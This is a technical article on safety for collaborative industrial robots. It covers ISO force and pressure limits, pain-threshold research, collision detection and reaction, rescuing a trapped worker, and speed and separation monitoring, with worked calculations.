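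The sheltered-workshop study shows how a team can apply both limits. The researchers limited a KUKA arm to 25 newton-meters of torque at a joint and placed it so that the contact point would be 0.8 meters from that joint. This gives a force of 31 newtons and, over an assumed contact area of 4 square centimeters, a pressure of 7.8 newtons per square centimeter, which is far below the pressure limit for the face. The calculation is sound for steady pushing, but the peak force of an impact also depends on the arm's speed and mass.

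Zanella and colleagues suggest that a robot can move faster in proportion to the contact area, but that can be true only until the force limit becomes the stricter one. A small experiment also casts doubt on the idea that a larger surface always hurts less. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues pressed metal blocks of three sizes against six points on the arms and hands of 11 men (*The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, 2026). At every point, the middle size, 14 millimeters square, needed the most force to cause pain. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with the 7-millimeter block, 64 with the 14-millimeter block and 32 with the 24-millimeter block.

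They cannot yet explain this. The group was small, and the operator, who turned the crank by hand, knew which block was in use. But the Mainz project and several later studies also used a 14-millimeter block, so if the result holds, those studies may have underestimated how sensitive people are to larger and smaller surfaces.

### Measuring a contact

Annex N of ISO 10218-2:2025 covers measuring force and pressure in the finished application. The usual force gauge contains a spring and a damping layer that imitate the relevant part of the body. An engineer mounts it where the robot could hit or trap someone, runs the robot's program and records the force over time. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes checking the recorded force for a hand against a limit of 280 newtons during the first half second and 140 newtons after that.

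If the force is too high, the engineer lowers the speed and tries again. Kirschner and colleagues timed this procedure. Setting up the gauge took about half an hour per position, and they needed about six attempts to find the highest acceptable speed. Testing one position and one body part took 52 minutes. Three contact points and two body parts took more than five hours, without pressure measurements. Since every change to the cell requires a new validation, they conclude that the procedure makes frequently changing workstations uneconomical. They propose that engineers start from ready-made maps of the force a given arm produces at each speed and position, so that they need only a few attempts.

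Pressure is harder to measure than force. Behrens and colleagues used a thin sensor film with an error of up to 10 percent. The film did not cover the rounded edges of their metal block, so they estimated the missing values. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, also tried a film but discarded the data because the film did not cover the contact area evenly and was probably too slow for such short impacts. An engineer in a factory is unlikely to do better with similar equipment. Lucas and colleagues hope to build a test dummy that detects painful contact, with separate sensor layers for the skin and the deeper tissue.

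### How well the formula predicts the force

Kirschner and colleagues also compared the formula with measurements on four commercial arms. Each arm struck a force gauge, representing a hand that could not recoil, at roughly the speed at which the formula predicts 280 newtons. The measured peaks ranged from 228 to 427 newtons, with the highest from an arm made by Techman. That arm produced only 292 newtons at the same speed when the gauge was 20 centimeters farther from the arm's base. The specification's rule for the robot's mass can't account for this difference, because it gives the same mass for every posture.

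The obvious remedy is to calculate the mass from the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues recommend this, and say that it improves both safety and speed. For an arm made by Franka Emika, the specification's rule gives 5.5 kilograms and the more precise method 2.9. But when Kirschner and colleagues ran that arm at the higher speed that the lower mass permits, the peak reached 413 newtons. A likely reason is that the model treats the arm as a coasting mass, while in a real arm the motors keep pushing until the controller reacts. A better value for the mass can therefore make the prediction worse for a clamped hand. (The paper also reports that the formula overestimates forces on the back, but the speeds it lists for those tests don't follow from the formula, so this result is hard to use.)

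The force limit for brief clamping is also unclear, because ISO/TS 15066 defines quasi-static contact in two ways. One definition covers any contact in which the body part cannot recoil, and the other also requires the force to last for an extended time. Many robot arms retract as soon as they detect a collision, so they may trap a hand only briefly. Under the first definition, the limit for such a contact is 140 newtons. But the certification company TÜV Austria has published an interpretation that treats contact of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards, which would allow 280 newtons.

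Zanella and colleagues object that the specification lowers the force limit for clamped contacts but keeps a formula that assumes the hand can recoil. For the 10-kilogram arm in the example, the formula would permit 0.68 meters per second against a clamped hand instead of 0.16, and the arm would arrive with almost 18 times the energy. Measurement is the main protection against this error, because a gauge on a solid bench, like a clamped hand, doesn't recoil, but it works only if the engineer has recognized every place where the arm could trap someone.

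### What newer experiments say about the limits

Han and colleagues swung a 13-kilogram pendulum at the upper arm and thigh of 37 men aged 19 to 32. They raised the speed from 0.8 to at most 2 meters per second and stopped when the man reported pain. One impactor was a cylinder with a radius of 40 millimeters, and the other was a wedge with an edge radius of 5 millimeters. The table compares the study's 75th percentiles with impact limits from two other sources.

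| Place on the body | ISO/TS 15066 | Han and colleagues, cylinder | Han and colleagues, wedge | Behrens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm (deltoid) | 300 N | 272 N | 168 N | 115 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 311 N | 255 N | 204 N |

In both experiments, pain began below the ISO limits, but by different amounts. Behrens and colleagues strapped the limb in place and hit it with a foam-covered disk 30 millimeters wide, while Han and colleagues left the limb free and mostly used larger surfaces. Either setup can match a real accident, depending on whether the worker is leaning against a bench or standing in the open.

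For most parts of the hand, however, Behrens and colleagues propose impact limits of 250 to 390 newtons, in line with the ISO limit of 280. For the lower back, they propose 180 newtons instead of ISO's 420. In the worked example, that lower limit would cut the permissible speed from 0.8 to 0.34 meters per second. The ISO limits therefore seem about right for the hand, the part most likely to be near the gripper, and too high for much of the rest of the body.

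The ISO pressure limits may also be too high. They come from the Mainz data, and Behrens and colleagues found much lower thresholds when they tested a control group of 11 people with the same kind of metal block. At the 90th percentile, the threshold for the abdomen was 49 newtons per square centimeter, compared with 335 in the Mainz data. Averaged over the whole body, the Mainz values were almost three times as high. The Mainz pressure threshold for the abdomen is also hard to reconcile with the Mainz force threshold, which is only 36 newtons, since soft tissue should spread the force evenly over the block. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men and found values much closer to those of the control group. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but the discrepancy is large.

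Most of these newer experiments included only men, so their thresholds are probably too high for a mixed workforce. Behrens and colleagues tested both sexes and found differences at many points on the body. In their statistical model, men's thresholds for a blunt impact on the upper arm are about two-thirds higher than women's. They assumed that 70 percent of workers are men when they proposed their limits, so some of the limits would be too high for a production line where most workers are women.

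### Pain or injury as the criterion

Some researchers argue that the onset of pain is the wrong criterion because it makes robots needlessly slow. Behrens and colleagues cite early studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the force that first caused pain. Because the permissible speed is proportional to the force limit, setting the limit at the onset of injury would let robot arms move about three times as fast. People can also bear much more force than it takes to cause pain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, 40 men reported the onset of pain at average forces of 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the body part, and their maximum bearable pain at 90 to 430 newtons. Kirschner and colleagues add that risk assessments are supposed to consider the severity of harm, which pain does not measure.

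The main reply is that nobody has good data on where minor injuries begin. Zanella and colleagues note that injury figures mostly come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which do not reliably show when slight damage starts in living tissue. In 2022, Behrens and colleagues knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury in several people. Pain thresholds are easier to establish because volunteers can stop the test before they are harmed. None of the 112 people in the study by Behrens and colleagues suffered even slight injuries, and Han and colleagues found only reddened skin, in two cases.

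The newer measurements also weaken the case for higher limits. If pain on the upper arm begins at 115 newtons, the current impact limit of 300 newtons is already 2.6 times that threshold, and bruising may start at three times. Han and colleagues describe the ISO force limits as limits for the onset of injury. Tripling them all would therefore be reckless, although a criterion based on injury could make sense once there are enough data for each part of the body.

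### How much speed the limits cost

The loss of speed is greatest when the robot has no information about the person. Its speed limit then has to be low enough for a collision with the face, the most sensitive part of the body. For the Franka arm without a payload, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.15 meters per second, or 0.10 if the arm could also clamp the head against something. If the robot could detect that only an arm or the torso was within reach and that nothing behind the person could trap them, it could move more than ten times as fast.

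Few factories have sensors that can make this distinction reliably, but simpler measures can recover some of the speed. An installer can keep the arm low, so that it can't reach a standing worker's head, and leave enough space around it that it can't trap anyone. Soft padding also helps, because it acts as a second spring in series with the tissue. Padding as stiff as the hand would halve the combined stiffness and raise the permissible speed by about 40 percent. In the tests on soft skins, which used a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa, including the padding in the formula generally made it more accurate for padded arms.

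These measures still leave the arm slow when nobody is near it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* identifies this as a weakness of most PFL methods, which assume that contact is possible at any moment. An arm that can measure its distance from people only needs to stay within the contact limits when someone is close enough for it to touch.

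## How a robot detects a collision and what it does next

A speed limit keeps the first impact mild, but the arm will keep pushing if it continues its program. To prevent this, the controller has to detect the contact, which is difficult because the joints are always under load. An arm holding a 2-kilogram part 0.8 meters from its shoulder joint needs about 16 newton-meters of torque there just to hold the part. A person pushing down on the part with 20 newtons adds about 16 more. The controller has to distinguish that push from the weight of the part, the torque that moves the arm, and any contact the job requires, such as pressing a plug into a socket.

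### Where to measure a contact

| Sensor | Contacts it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Motor current | Anywhere on the arm | Friction in the gears masks light contacts |
| Joint torque sensors | Anywhere on the arm | Extra cost, and slightly flexible joints |
| Wrist force sensor | The gripper and tool only | No signal from a blow to the elbow |
| Sensitive skin | Wherever the skin is | Extra hardware over the whole arm |

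Motor current is roughly proportional to the motor's torque, and it is the cheapest signal to use because the drives already measure it. The simplest detectors stop the arm when the current, or its rate of change, exceeds a fixed limit. *Robot Collisions*, a survey of detection methods by Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), rates both versions as insensitive. The limit has to be above any value reached in normal motion, so a slow push on a lightly loaded arm stays well below it. Another industrial method records the torques along a fixed path and compares them with those of each later run. It works well despite friction, but someone has to repeat the recording whenever the path changes.

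Joint torque sensors measure the load on the arm's side of the gears, so friction in the motor and gears hardly affects their readings. A touch-sensitive skin locates a contact directly, but according to the survey, doing without one is more practical and reliable.

### The momentum observer

The survey's preferred method is the generalized-momentum observer, which goes back to papers by De Luca and Mattone from 2004 and 2005. People who helped develop the method wrote the survey, so its ranking isn't independent, but KUKA and Franka Emika have both built the method into commercial arms.

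The method uses the fact that a joint's momentum changes only when a torque acts on it. If the controller can account for the motor's torque and for gravity, any remaining change in momentum must come from outside. The calculation uses these quantities, with one value per joint for each except *M*, which is a matrix:

- *q* and *q̇* are the joint angles and joint speeds, which the controller gets from position sensors.
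- *M*(*q*) is the arm's inertia in its current posture, taken from a model of the arm.
- *p* = *M*(*q*)*q̇* is the generalized momentum.
- *τ*ₘ is the torque from the motors, or the reading of the joint torque sensors.
- *β* is the model's value for gravity and for the forces that moving joints exert on each other.
- *τ*ₑₓₜ is the unknown torque from an outside contact.

Without friction, the momentum changes at the rate

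d*p*/d*t* = *τ*ₘ − *β* + *τ*ₑₓₜ.

The observer adds up the torques it can account for and compares the total with the change in momentum since time zero. The difference, multiplied by a gain *K*, is the residual *r*:

*r*(*t*) = *K* [*p*(*t*) − *p*(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (*τ*ₘ − *β* + *r*) d*s*].

The residual also appears inside the integral, which keeps the difference from piling up forever. Differentiating the formula and inserting the equation for d*p*/d*t* gives

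d*r*/d*t* = *K*(*τ*ₑₓₜ − *r*).

The residual therefore follows the outside torque with a lag of about 1/*K* seconds and returns to zero when the contact ends. The controller detects a collision when the residual at any joint exceeds a threshold.

A robot could also calculate the outside torque directly from its joints' accelerations, but most robots measure only joint angles, and differentiating those twice amplifies the noise too much. Another method tracks the arm's energy instead of its momentum. In a test by Haddadin and colleagues, this method missed a strong push on a stationary arm, because a force transfers no energy to an arm that doesn't move.

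The residuals also indicate where contact occurred. A push on the forearm loads joints between the base and the forearm but not those farther out, so the outermost joint with a clear residual identifies the part of the arm that was hit. In another test from the survey, a person's hand blocked the fourth link of a seven-joint arm. Only the residuals at joints 2 and 4 exceeded their thresholds, because the force produced no torque at joints 1 and 3. The controller identified the correct link, and the arm came to rest in about 200 milliseconds.

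The same dependence on leverage means that joint sensing can miss some contacts. If someone pushes straight along a robot's fully outstretched arm toward its shoulder, the structure can absorb the force without loading any joint. Contacts close to the base are also hard to measure, and joint signals alone can't separate several simultaneous contacts.

### Choosing the threshold

The residual can be above zero without contact because the model and sensors are imperfect. Engineers therefore run the arm through its motions with nothing touching it, record the largest residual at each joint and set the detection threshold a margin above it. This prevents most nuisance stops, but the controller misses light contacts and detects soft ones late.

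Suppose a joint has a threshold of 4 newton-meters and a gain of 50 per second, and someone suddenly pushes on the arm 0.4 meters from the joint. A push of 50 newtons exceeds the threshold after about 4 milliseconds, a push of 25 newtons after 10 milliseconds, and a push of 12 newtons after 36 milliseconds. A push of 9 newtons never reaches the threshold.

A higher gain would shorten these delays but also amplify the noise. In the survey's simulations, almost immediate detection needed a gain of at least 500 per second, but the real arm could use only 25 to 75. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes the same trade-off for parallel robots, in which several legs carry one platform, and adds inertial sensors to avoid it.

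An incorrect payload setting causes both missed contacts and nuisance stops. Haddadin and colleagues attached 2.4 kilograms to an arm without entering the mass in its model, and the observer calculated an outside force of about 23.5 newtons, as if someone were pulling the arm down. In the example above, an unentered payload of 1 kilogram would produce a residual of 3.9 newton-meters, nearly reaching the threshold. A very light downward touch would then stop the arm, while an upward push would need about 20 newtons instead of 10. Raising the threshold would eliminate the nuisance stops but make the missed contacts worse. The proper remedy is to update the payload setting whenever the gripper picks something up.

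Friction is harder to correct for because it varies with temperature, load and wear. An arm that relies on motor current to detect collisions may stop when cold even though nothing has hit it, unless the threshold allows for the extra friction.

Impacts change torque faster than normal motion does, so a filter that passes only fast changes keeps their signal while removing much of the model's slow error. In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) used such a filter to lower their thresholds from 10 to 5 percent of each joint's maximum torque. But the filter also removes the signal of an arm slowly squeezing someone against a table, so an unfiltered detector has to run alongside it.

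### Why a force threshold cannot replace a speed limit

The contact force can exceed a detection threshold of 10 newtons because the arm keeps moving after contact. If an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second takes 14 milliseconds to detect a contact and another 200 to brake evenly to a stop, it travels 7 millimeters before braking starts and 50 millimeters while braking.

If a hand is clamped in the arm's path, the tissue stops the arm much sooner, but at a high force. With the hand stiffness of 75 newtons per millimeter used for the speed limits, the force reaches the 140-newton limit after less than 2 millimeters of compression. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms reaches that limit in about 4 milliseconds, before the controller has detected anything. The force then peaks at 433 newtons after 18 milliseconds. Braking hardly changes this peak, because stopping 10 kilograms from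 that speed in 200 milliseconds takes only 25 newtons.

Experiments support this for hard contacts. Haddadin and colleagues drove an arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 meters per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the estimated torque began to rise noticeably only about 5 milliseconds after the force did, partly because the arm bends slightly. The *IROS 2022 Experiment Description* (2022), a data sheet from the Technical University of Munich, compares nine ways for a Franka arm moving at 0.25 meters per second to react to a collision. Against a hard target that imitated a forehead, the average peak force was between 139 and 150 newtons for all nine.

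Detection helps more when the body part is soft and heavy, because the force builds up slowly. In the 2008 experiments, a robot arm struck a volunteer's chest at 0.7 meters per second, and the controller detected the collision after about 14 milliseconds. The force stayed below about 75 newtons with either of the two reactions tested, but exceeded 150 newtons when the arm did not react.

### Stopping, retreating or becoming compliant

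The choice of reaction matters more after the first peak. The table gives TUM's averages for a target that imitated a calf muscle. "Stop" means the arm holds the position at which it detected the contact. "Retreat" means it moves its joints away from the force, and "compliant" means the motors support only the arm's own weight.

| Speed at contact | Peak force with stop | Force after 0.5 s: stop | Retreat | Compliant |
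|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 m/s | 15 N | 4 N | 0.1 N | 1.5 N |
| 0.08 m/s | 27 N | 10 N | 0.1 N | 0 N |
| 0.15 m/s | 61 N | 23 N | 0.2 N | 0 N |
| 0.25 m/s | 121 N | 54 N | 0.1 N | 0.1 N |

After an arm stops, it keeps pressing on the person because it had already compressed the tissue when it detected the contact. It holds that position, and its motors resist anyone who tries to push it away. A faster arm probably presses in farther before it detects the contact, which would explain why the remaining force rises with speed. Even a remaining force of 54 newtons is well below the limit for a clamped hand, so an arm could pass a force test and still pin someone to a bench.

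Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues write in *Safe Robot Reflexes* that stopping is the only collision reaction that standards define. They explain that rapid stops became the norm because most injuries, and especially deaths, come from crushing after the impact. A stop prevents a powerful robot from crushing someone further. A light arm crushes with less force, so being trapped becomes a larger part of the problem.

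Retreating removes the force quickly, but the arm moves into space where someone else may be standing. If it holds a blade or a hook, pulling back could also cut or tear the skin. A compliant arm avoids sudden movements, and a trapped person can push it away. In the 2008 experiments, an arm moving at 0.2 meters per second bent the neck of a dummy that could not move back. The force kept growing in that test, but not when the researchers repeated it with collision detection and a compliant reaction. But compliance depends on the same payload setting as detection. If the model leaves out 2 kilograms of the payload, the arm sinks with a force of 20 newtons, possibly onto the person underneath.

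The researchers recommended combining the two, with a quick retreat first and then compliance. They also built a gentler response for deliberate contact. A light push slows the arm, a firmer one moves it back along the path it just took, and only a stronger force triggers the collision reaction. This suits a worker who wants to keep the arm away for a moment, and the path the arm just took is more likely to be clear than a new one.

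Vorndamme and colleagues propose choosing the robot's reaction to each collision case by case, after testing the possible reactions for hazards such as clamping, cutting and secondary collisions. The controller would need reliable information about what the arm has hit and what it is holding. For now, they rule out using machine learning to choose the reaction because it offers no safety guarantees.

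### Freeing a trapped person

When a robot arm has trapped someone, what a bystander should do depends on how the arm has reacted. If it is compliant, lifting it off by hand is usually quickest. Pressing the emergency stop first could make things worse, because the brakes would lock the arm in place. If the arm is still pushing or holding its position under power, the bystander should press the emergency stop, which keeps the arm from pushing harder but doesn't free the person. Nobody should restart the program while the person is trapped, because the next movement may take the arm farther down.

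The bystander then has to move the arm without its motors. On many arms this means releasing the brakes, often one joint at a time, and somebody must support the arm first. If a horizontal arm has 16 kilograms of moving parts spread evenly along its length and its far end rests on a hand, releasing the shoulder brake puts about half the arm's weight, or 78 newtons, on the hand. A large industrial arm may be too heavy to hold and need a hoist.

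A trained operator can also drive the arm away in manual mode at the lowest available speed. At the manual-mode speed limit, pressing the wrong key for a tenth of a second would move the arm 25 millimeters in the wrong direction. Staff therefore need to know where the brake release is and practice using it. For someone who works alone, a robot reaction that lets them free themselves is more useful than any rescue procedure.

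### Contact detection for learned policies

A momentum observer works the same way when a neural network controls the arm, because it uses measured motion and torque rather than the planned path. Distinguishing accidental from intended contact gets harder, though. With a fixed program, an engineer can raise the detection threshold for the two seconds in which the arm inserts a plug, but the arm may touch things at times nobody specified under a learned policy.

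Many such policies receive no force measurements. *PAC-ACT* (2026) used a contour-following task to test policies that rely on camera images and joint positions. One of them, ACT, had a median peak force of 105.4 newtons over 50 trials, against a safety threshold of 60. Further training with a reward for safe forces reduced the problem, but a policy that usually presses gently still needs a separate detector for the times it presses too hard.

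The policies are also too slow to detect collisions. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured 343 milliseconds for one calculation by a policy called π0.5 on a robot's onboard computer, and 177 milliseconds after optimization. An arm moving at 0.5 meters per second travels about 17 centimeters during the longer delay and 9 during the shorter one. Agarwal's separate safety filter took about 2 milliseconds and reduced collisions from 66 to 27 percent of simulated runs. The filter is meant to prevent contact, so these figures don't show how well it would detect a collision. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a similar filter that triggers an emergency stop when it finds no safe movement. If the arm is already touching a person, stopping could leave them trapped.

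*MAIA* (2026) comes closer to contact detection. It predicts how a contact will develop from camera images, planned movements and force readings, and is meant to flag trouble before the task fails. It notes that earlier monitors for learned policies seldom model the physical interaction. A robot could use such a prediction to slow its arm before the force builds up, which isn't possible with an observer that reacts only after contact. But because the predictor is itself learned, it makes more sense as an addition to the momentum observer than as a replacement.

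## How robots keep their distance in shared workspaces

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops a robot so that nobody can reach it while it is moving. Contact forces then matter much less, so the arm can move fast or carry a sharp tool while people work elsewhere in the room. However, the cell needs more floor space and a sensor that detects every person in time.

The sensor measures the distance to the nearest person many times a second. The safety controller compares this measurement with the protective separation distance, the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it. If the person is closer than that, the controller lowers the robot's speed limit or triggers a protective stop, usually followed by monitored standstill.

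### The protective separation distance

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives it as a sum of six terms:

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ

- *S*ₕ is the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped. It equals the person's speed times the sum of the reaction time and the stopping time.
- *S*ᵣ is the distance the robot covers during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
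- *S*ₛ is the robot's braking distance.
- *C* is the intrusion allowance, the distance that a part of the body can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*ₕ is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- *Z*ᵣ is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Most industrial installations do not measure how fast a person is moving, according to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). Designers therefore assume that a person is walking straight at the robot at 1.6 meters per second, a brisk pace.

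Suppose a robot moves at 1 meter per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person can walk 0.64 meters in those 0.4 seconds. The robot travels 0.10 meters before braking and 0.15 meters while braking. Adding an intrusion allowance of 0.85 meters and a total position uncertainty of 0.10 meters brings the sum to 1.84 meters. The table shows the same calculation, in centimeters, for slower robots with the same brakes.

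| Robot speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Braking distance | Allowance and uncertainties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 64 | 10 | 15 | 95 | 184 |
| 0.5 m/s | 40 | 5 | 4 | 95 | 144 |
| 0.25 m/s | 28 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 95 | 126 |

Cutting the robot's speed by three quarters shortens the separation distance by less than a third, because more than half of the original distance does not depend on speed. Using a better sensor can save more space than slowing the robot. With an intrusion allowance of 0.25 meters instead of 0.85, the robot could run at full speed with a separation of 1.24 meters.

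The calculated distance is accurate only if its inputs are, and some of them change after installation. If worn brakes or a heavier payload halved the deceleration, the robot in the example would need 2.47 meters instead of 1.84. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the measured separation is 2 meters. That is enough under nominal values, which require 1.90 meters, but 0.86 meters short when the calculation uses cautious values for the conditions of the day. The paper lists heat, payload, wear and dirty sensors among the causes.

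### Checking the inputs against the standards

Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025 moved the formulas from ISO/TS 15066 into its normative Annex L, making them binding. The robot's instruction handbook must also state the stopping distances and the number of people for which the speed and separation monitoring (SSM) application is designed.

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, which covers the positioning of safeguards on machinery in general. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, shows that the 2024 edition keeps 1.6 meters per second for walking and uses 2 meters per second for a reaching arm. For a hazard that moves, the 2024 edition calculates

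*S* = *KT* + *D* + *M* + *Z*,

where *K* is the person's speed, *T* the overall response time, *D* the intrusion allowance, *M* the movement of the hazard and *Z* a supplement for uncertainties. In the example, *KT* is 0.64 meters and *M* is 0.25, so the total is again 1.84. The new formula also has a term for a machine that is still accelerating when the sensor detects someone.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) describes these speeds as proven in practice but excludes running, jumping and falling. A worker jogging at 3 meters per second would cover 1.2 meters before the robot in the example stopped, about twice the distance the calculation allows.

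The intrusion allowance of 0.85 meters, roughly the length of an arm, needs the most care because it is not right for every sensor. In the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the allowance for a horizontal field is 1.2 meters minus 0.4 times the height of the field, with a minimum of 0.85 meters. A scanner mounted 0.3 meters above the floor therefore needs an allowance of 1.08 meters, which raises the total in the example to 2.07 meters. The allowance would fall to 0.85 meters only if the field were almost 0.9 meters high, and someone could then crawl underneath it.

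The 2024 edition renames this allowance the "reaching distance". According to the trade publication Controls Drives Automation, designers now determine it from how far someone could reach over, through or under an upright field, and flat-rate values have simplified the calculation for horizontal fields.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, and for dated references only the cited edition applies. But a new edition of ISO 13855 had come out three months before *Robotics* did, so a designer has to decide which edition to follow. Until ISO updates the reference, the cautious course is to calculate the distance with both editions and use the larger result.

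### From a distance to a speed command

The sum can also be solved for the robot's speed. If *d* is the measured distance, *A* the total of the allowance and uncertainties, *T* the reaction time, *a* the robot's deceleration and *v*ₕ the person's speed, the highest permissible speed is

*v* = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*d* − *A*)) − *aT* − *v*ₕ.

The robot in the example may move at 1 meter per second when the person is 1.84 meters away and at 0.58 meters per second when the person is 1.5 meters away. At 1.11 meters, it must be stationary.

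Many cells use a few fixed zones instead of a continuous calculation. In the usual arrangement, the robot runs at full speed while people are in the green zone, slows when someone enters the yellow zone and stops when someone enters the red zone. If the slow speed is 0.25 meters per second, the red zone in the example begins 1.26 meters from the robot. The yellow zone must begin at about 2 meters, because the person and the robot together cover another 0.76 meters while the robot slows.

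A compromise is to reduce the robot's speed evenly across the outer zone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026) describes two production cells that work this way. The speed falls linearly from normal at the edge of the outer field to zero at the edge of the inner one. The advantage of a linear rule over more elaborate ones is that the safety assessor can understand it during acceptance testing.

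### What each sensor can miss

| Sensor | What it covers | What it can miss | What happens when its view is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | One opening | Anyone who has already passed through | The robot stops, as it would for a person |
| Laser scanner | A flat layer, often at shin height | An arm or torso above the layer, or someone behind an object | An object in the protective field stops the robot, but a fixture that the field excludes leaves a blind area behind it |
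| Safety-rated 3D camera | A volume | Anyone hidden behind a person, a machine or the arm | The system can treat hidden space as occupied and slow or stop the robot |
| Radar | A volume, even in dust or poor light | Someone behind metal, or a very still person if the sensor responds mainly to movement | Some models detect that something has covered them and stop the robot |
| Proximity skin | The space close to the arm | Anyone beyond its short range or near an uncovered tool | A workpiece can cover part of the skin, so the system needs a check for this |

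A light curtain detects when something crosses a line but doesn't measure how far away the person is, so the designer has to assume that anyone who crosses it is heading toward the robot.

Cameras give much more information. The 2022 technical specification IEC TS 61496-4-3 covers stereo-vision safety devices, and manufacturers have since begun to offer certified systems that track people in real time. However, a ceiling camera loses sight of a worker's hand whenever the robot's arm moves between them. The system must then treat the hand as still present, and allow for the possibility that it may have moved toward the robot, until it can measure the hand's position again. A second camera on the other side helps but adds cost and calibration work.

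Sensors on the arm avoid much of this problem. *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays* (2019) describes rangefinders mounted on the arm, which move with it and measure distance from the parts that could hit someone. Some sensing skins detect people only at close range, which limits how fast the robot can move. With the reaction time and brakes in the example, a skin with a range of 20 centimeters would permit a speed of only about 0.07 meters per second, even with no allowance for uncertainty. Such a skin works better as an addition to power and force limiting than as the only sensor for SSM.

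Other researchers try to locate workers by radio. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) includes detection errors in the protective distance. It treats uncertainty about the robot's position as negligible compared with uncertainty about the worker's. Each centimeter of uncertainty adds a centimeter to the required separation, so an imprecise sensor makes the robot's work cell larger even if it detects every worker.

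Manufacturers have begun to sell arms with built-in proximity sensing. Mantis Robotics claims in *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) that its arm is the first high-speed industrial robot certified to work without a fence, and that it removes the trade-off between safety and speed. The company says the testing company SGS Fimko issued the certificate and that all of the arm's safety features meet PL d. The press release gives a top speed of 10 meters per second and a reach of 0.9 meters, but no detection range or stopping distance.

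At that speed, the arm would travel a meter, more than its reach, in 0.1 seconds. It can therefore use its top speed only when people are well away, as with any other form of SSM. Since the certificate covers ISO 10218-1 but not Part 2, a buyer who adds a gripper, a workpiece and a table still has to assess the finished application.

### Resuming when a person leaves

After an SSM stop, the robot can resume by itself once the person has moved far enough away. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* contrasts this with the light curtains that most factories use. Some published methods that measure the person's position continuously let the robot keep working with someone only about 20 centimeters away. A person walking covers that distance in an eighth of a second, so the arm must move very slowly or be able to stop almost at once.

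*Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (2018) describes a test with a depth camera and a small Nao robot. The robot slowed when a person's wrist came within 41 centimeters of its hand, stopped at 26 centimeters, and resumed when the wrist left the zone. The limits for the nose were 36 and 21 centimeters, which shows that a system can set separate limits for each part of the body. These distances are far too short for an industrial arm.

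The robot should return to normal speed only when the person is farther away than they were when it slowed down. If the two distances were the same, someone shifting their weight at the boundary would make the robot stop and start repeatedly, which wears out the machine and makes its movements hard to anticipate. The study of rangefinders on the arm adds a recovery distance to prevent this.

A worse problem arises when the sensor loses track of a person. Suppose a technician walks up to a stopped arm and climbs onto the base of the fixture to reach a jammed part. Her legs are now above the layer the scanner covers. The scanner detects no one, so the arm restarts automatically with her next to it. If a colleague had to reset the arm manually, they would at least have a chance to notice her first.

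The general standard on positioning safeguards requires designers to check whether a whole person can get inside the protected space. If so, they must add measures to prevent a restart while someone is inside. They can monitor the interior with more sensors, such as a second scanner at a different height. They can also allow automatic resumption only when the person stayed in the outer zone, and require a manual reset if anyone came closer. Physical changes can help too, such as a sloping cover that prevents people from standing on the fixture.

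Tracking is harder when several people are in the cell. If two workers pass close to each other, the system may merge them into one and let the robot resume when the first walks away, even though the other is still there. The handbook must state how many people the application allows, which helps if someone enforces the limit.

### Control barrier functions

Zones change the robot's speed in steps, and even a continuous speed limit only slows the robot along its planned path. A control barrier function adds the separation requirement to the calculation of each motor command, so the robot can also move aside. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 is compatible with this approach, because its definition of speed and separation control includes changing the machine's trajectory.

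The function *h* is positive while the robot's situation is safe and zero at the limit. The controller accepts only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant. The margin may therefore shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If *h* is simply the distance beyond the required minimum and *γ* is 2 per second, the gap may close at 1 meter per second when 50 centimeters of margin remain, and at 10 centimeters per second when 5 centimeters remain. At each step, an optimizer selects the permitted command closest to the one the robot's task calls for.

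Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, calculate *h* by predicting the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began emergency braking now, then subtracting a minimum distance of 0.25 meters. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration instead of assuming a steady approach at 1.6 meters per second. The current distance alone is not a good choice for *h*, because an arm cannot brake instantly.

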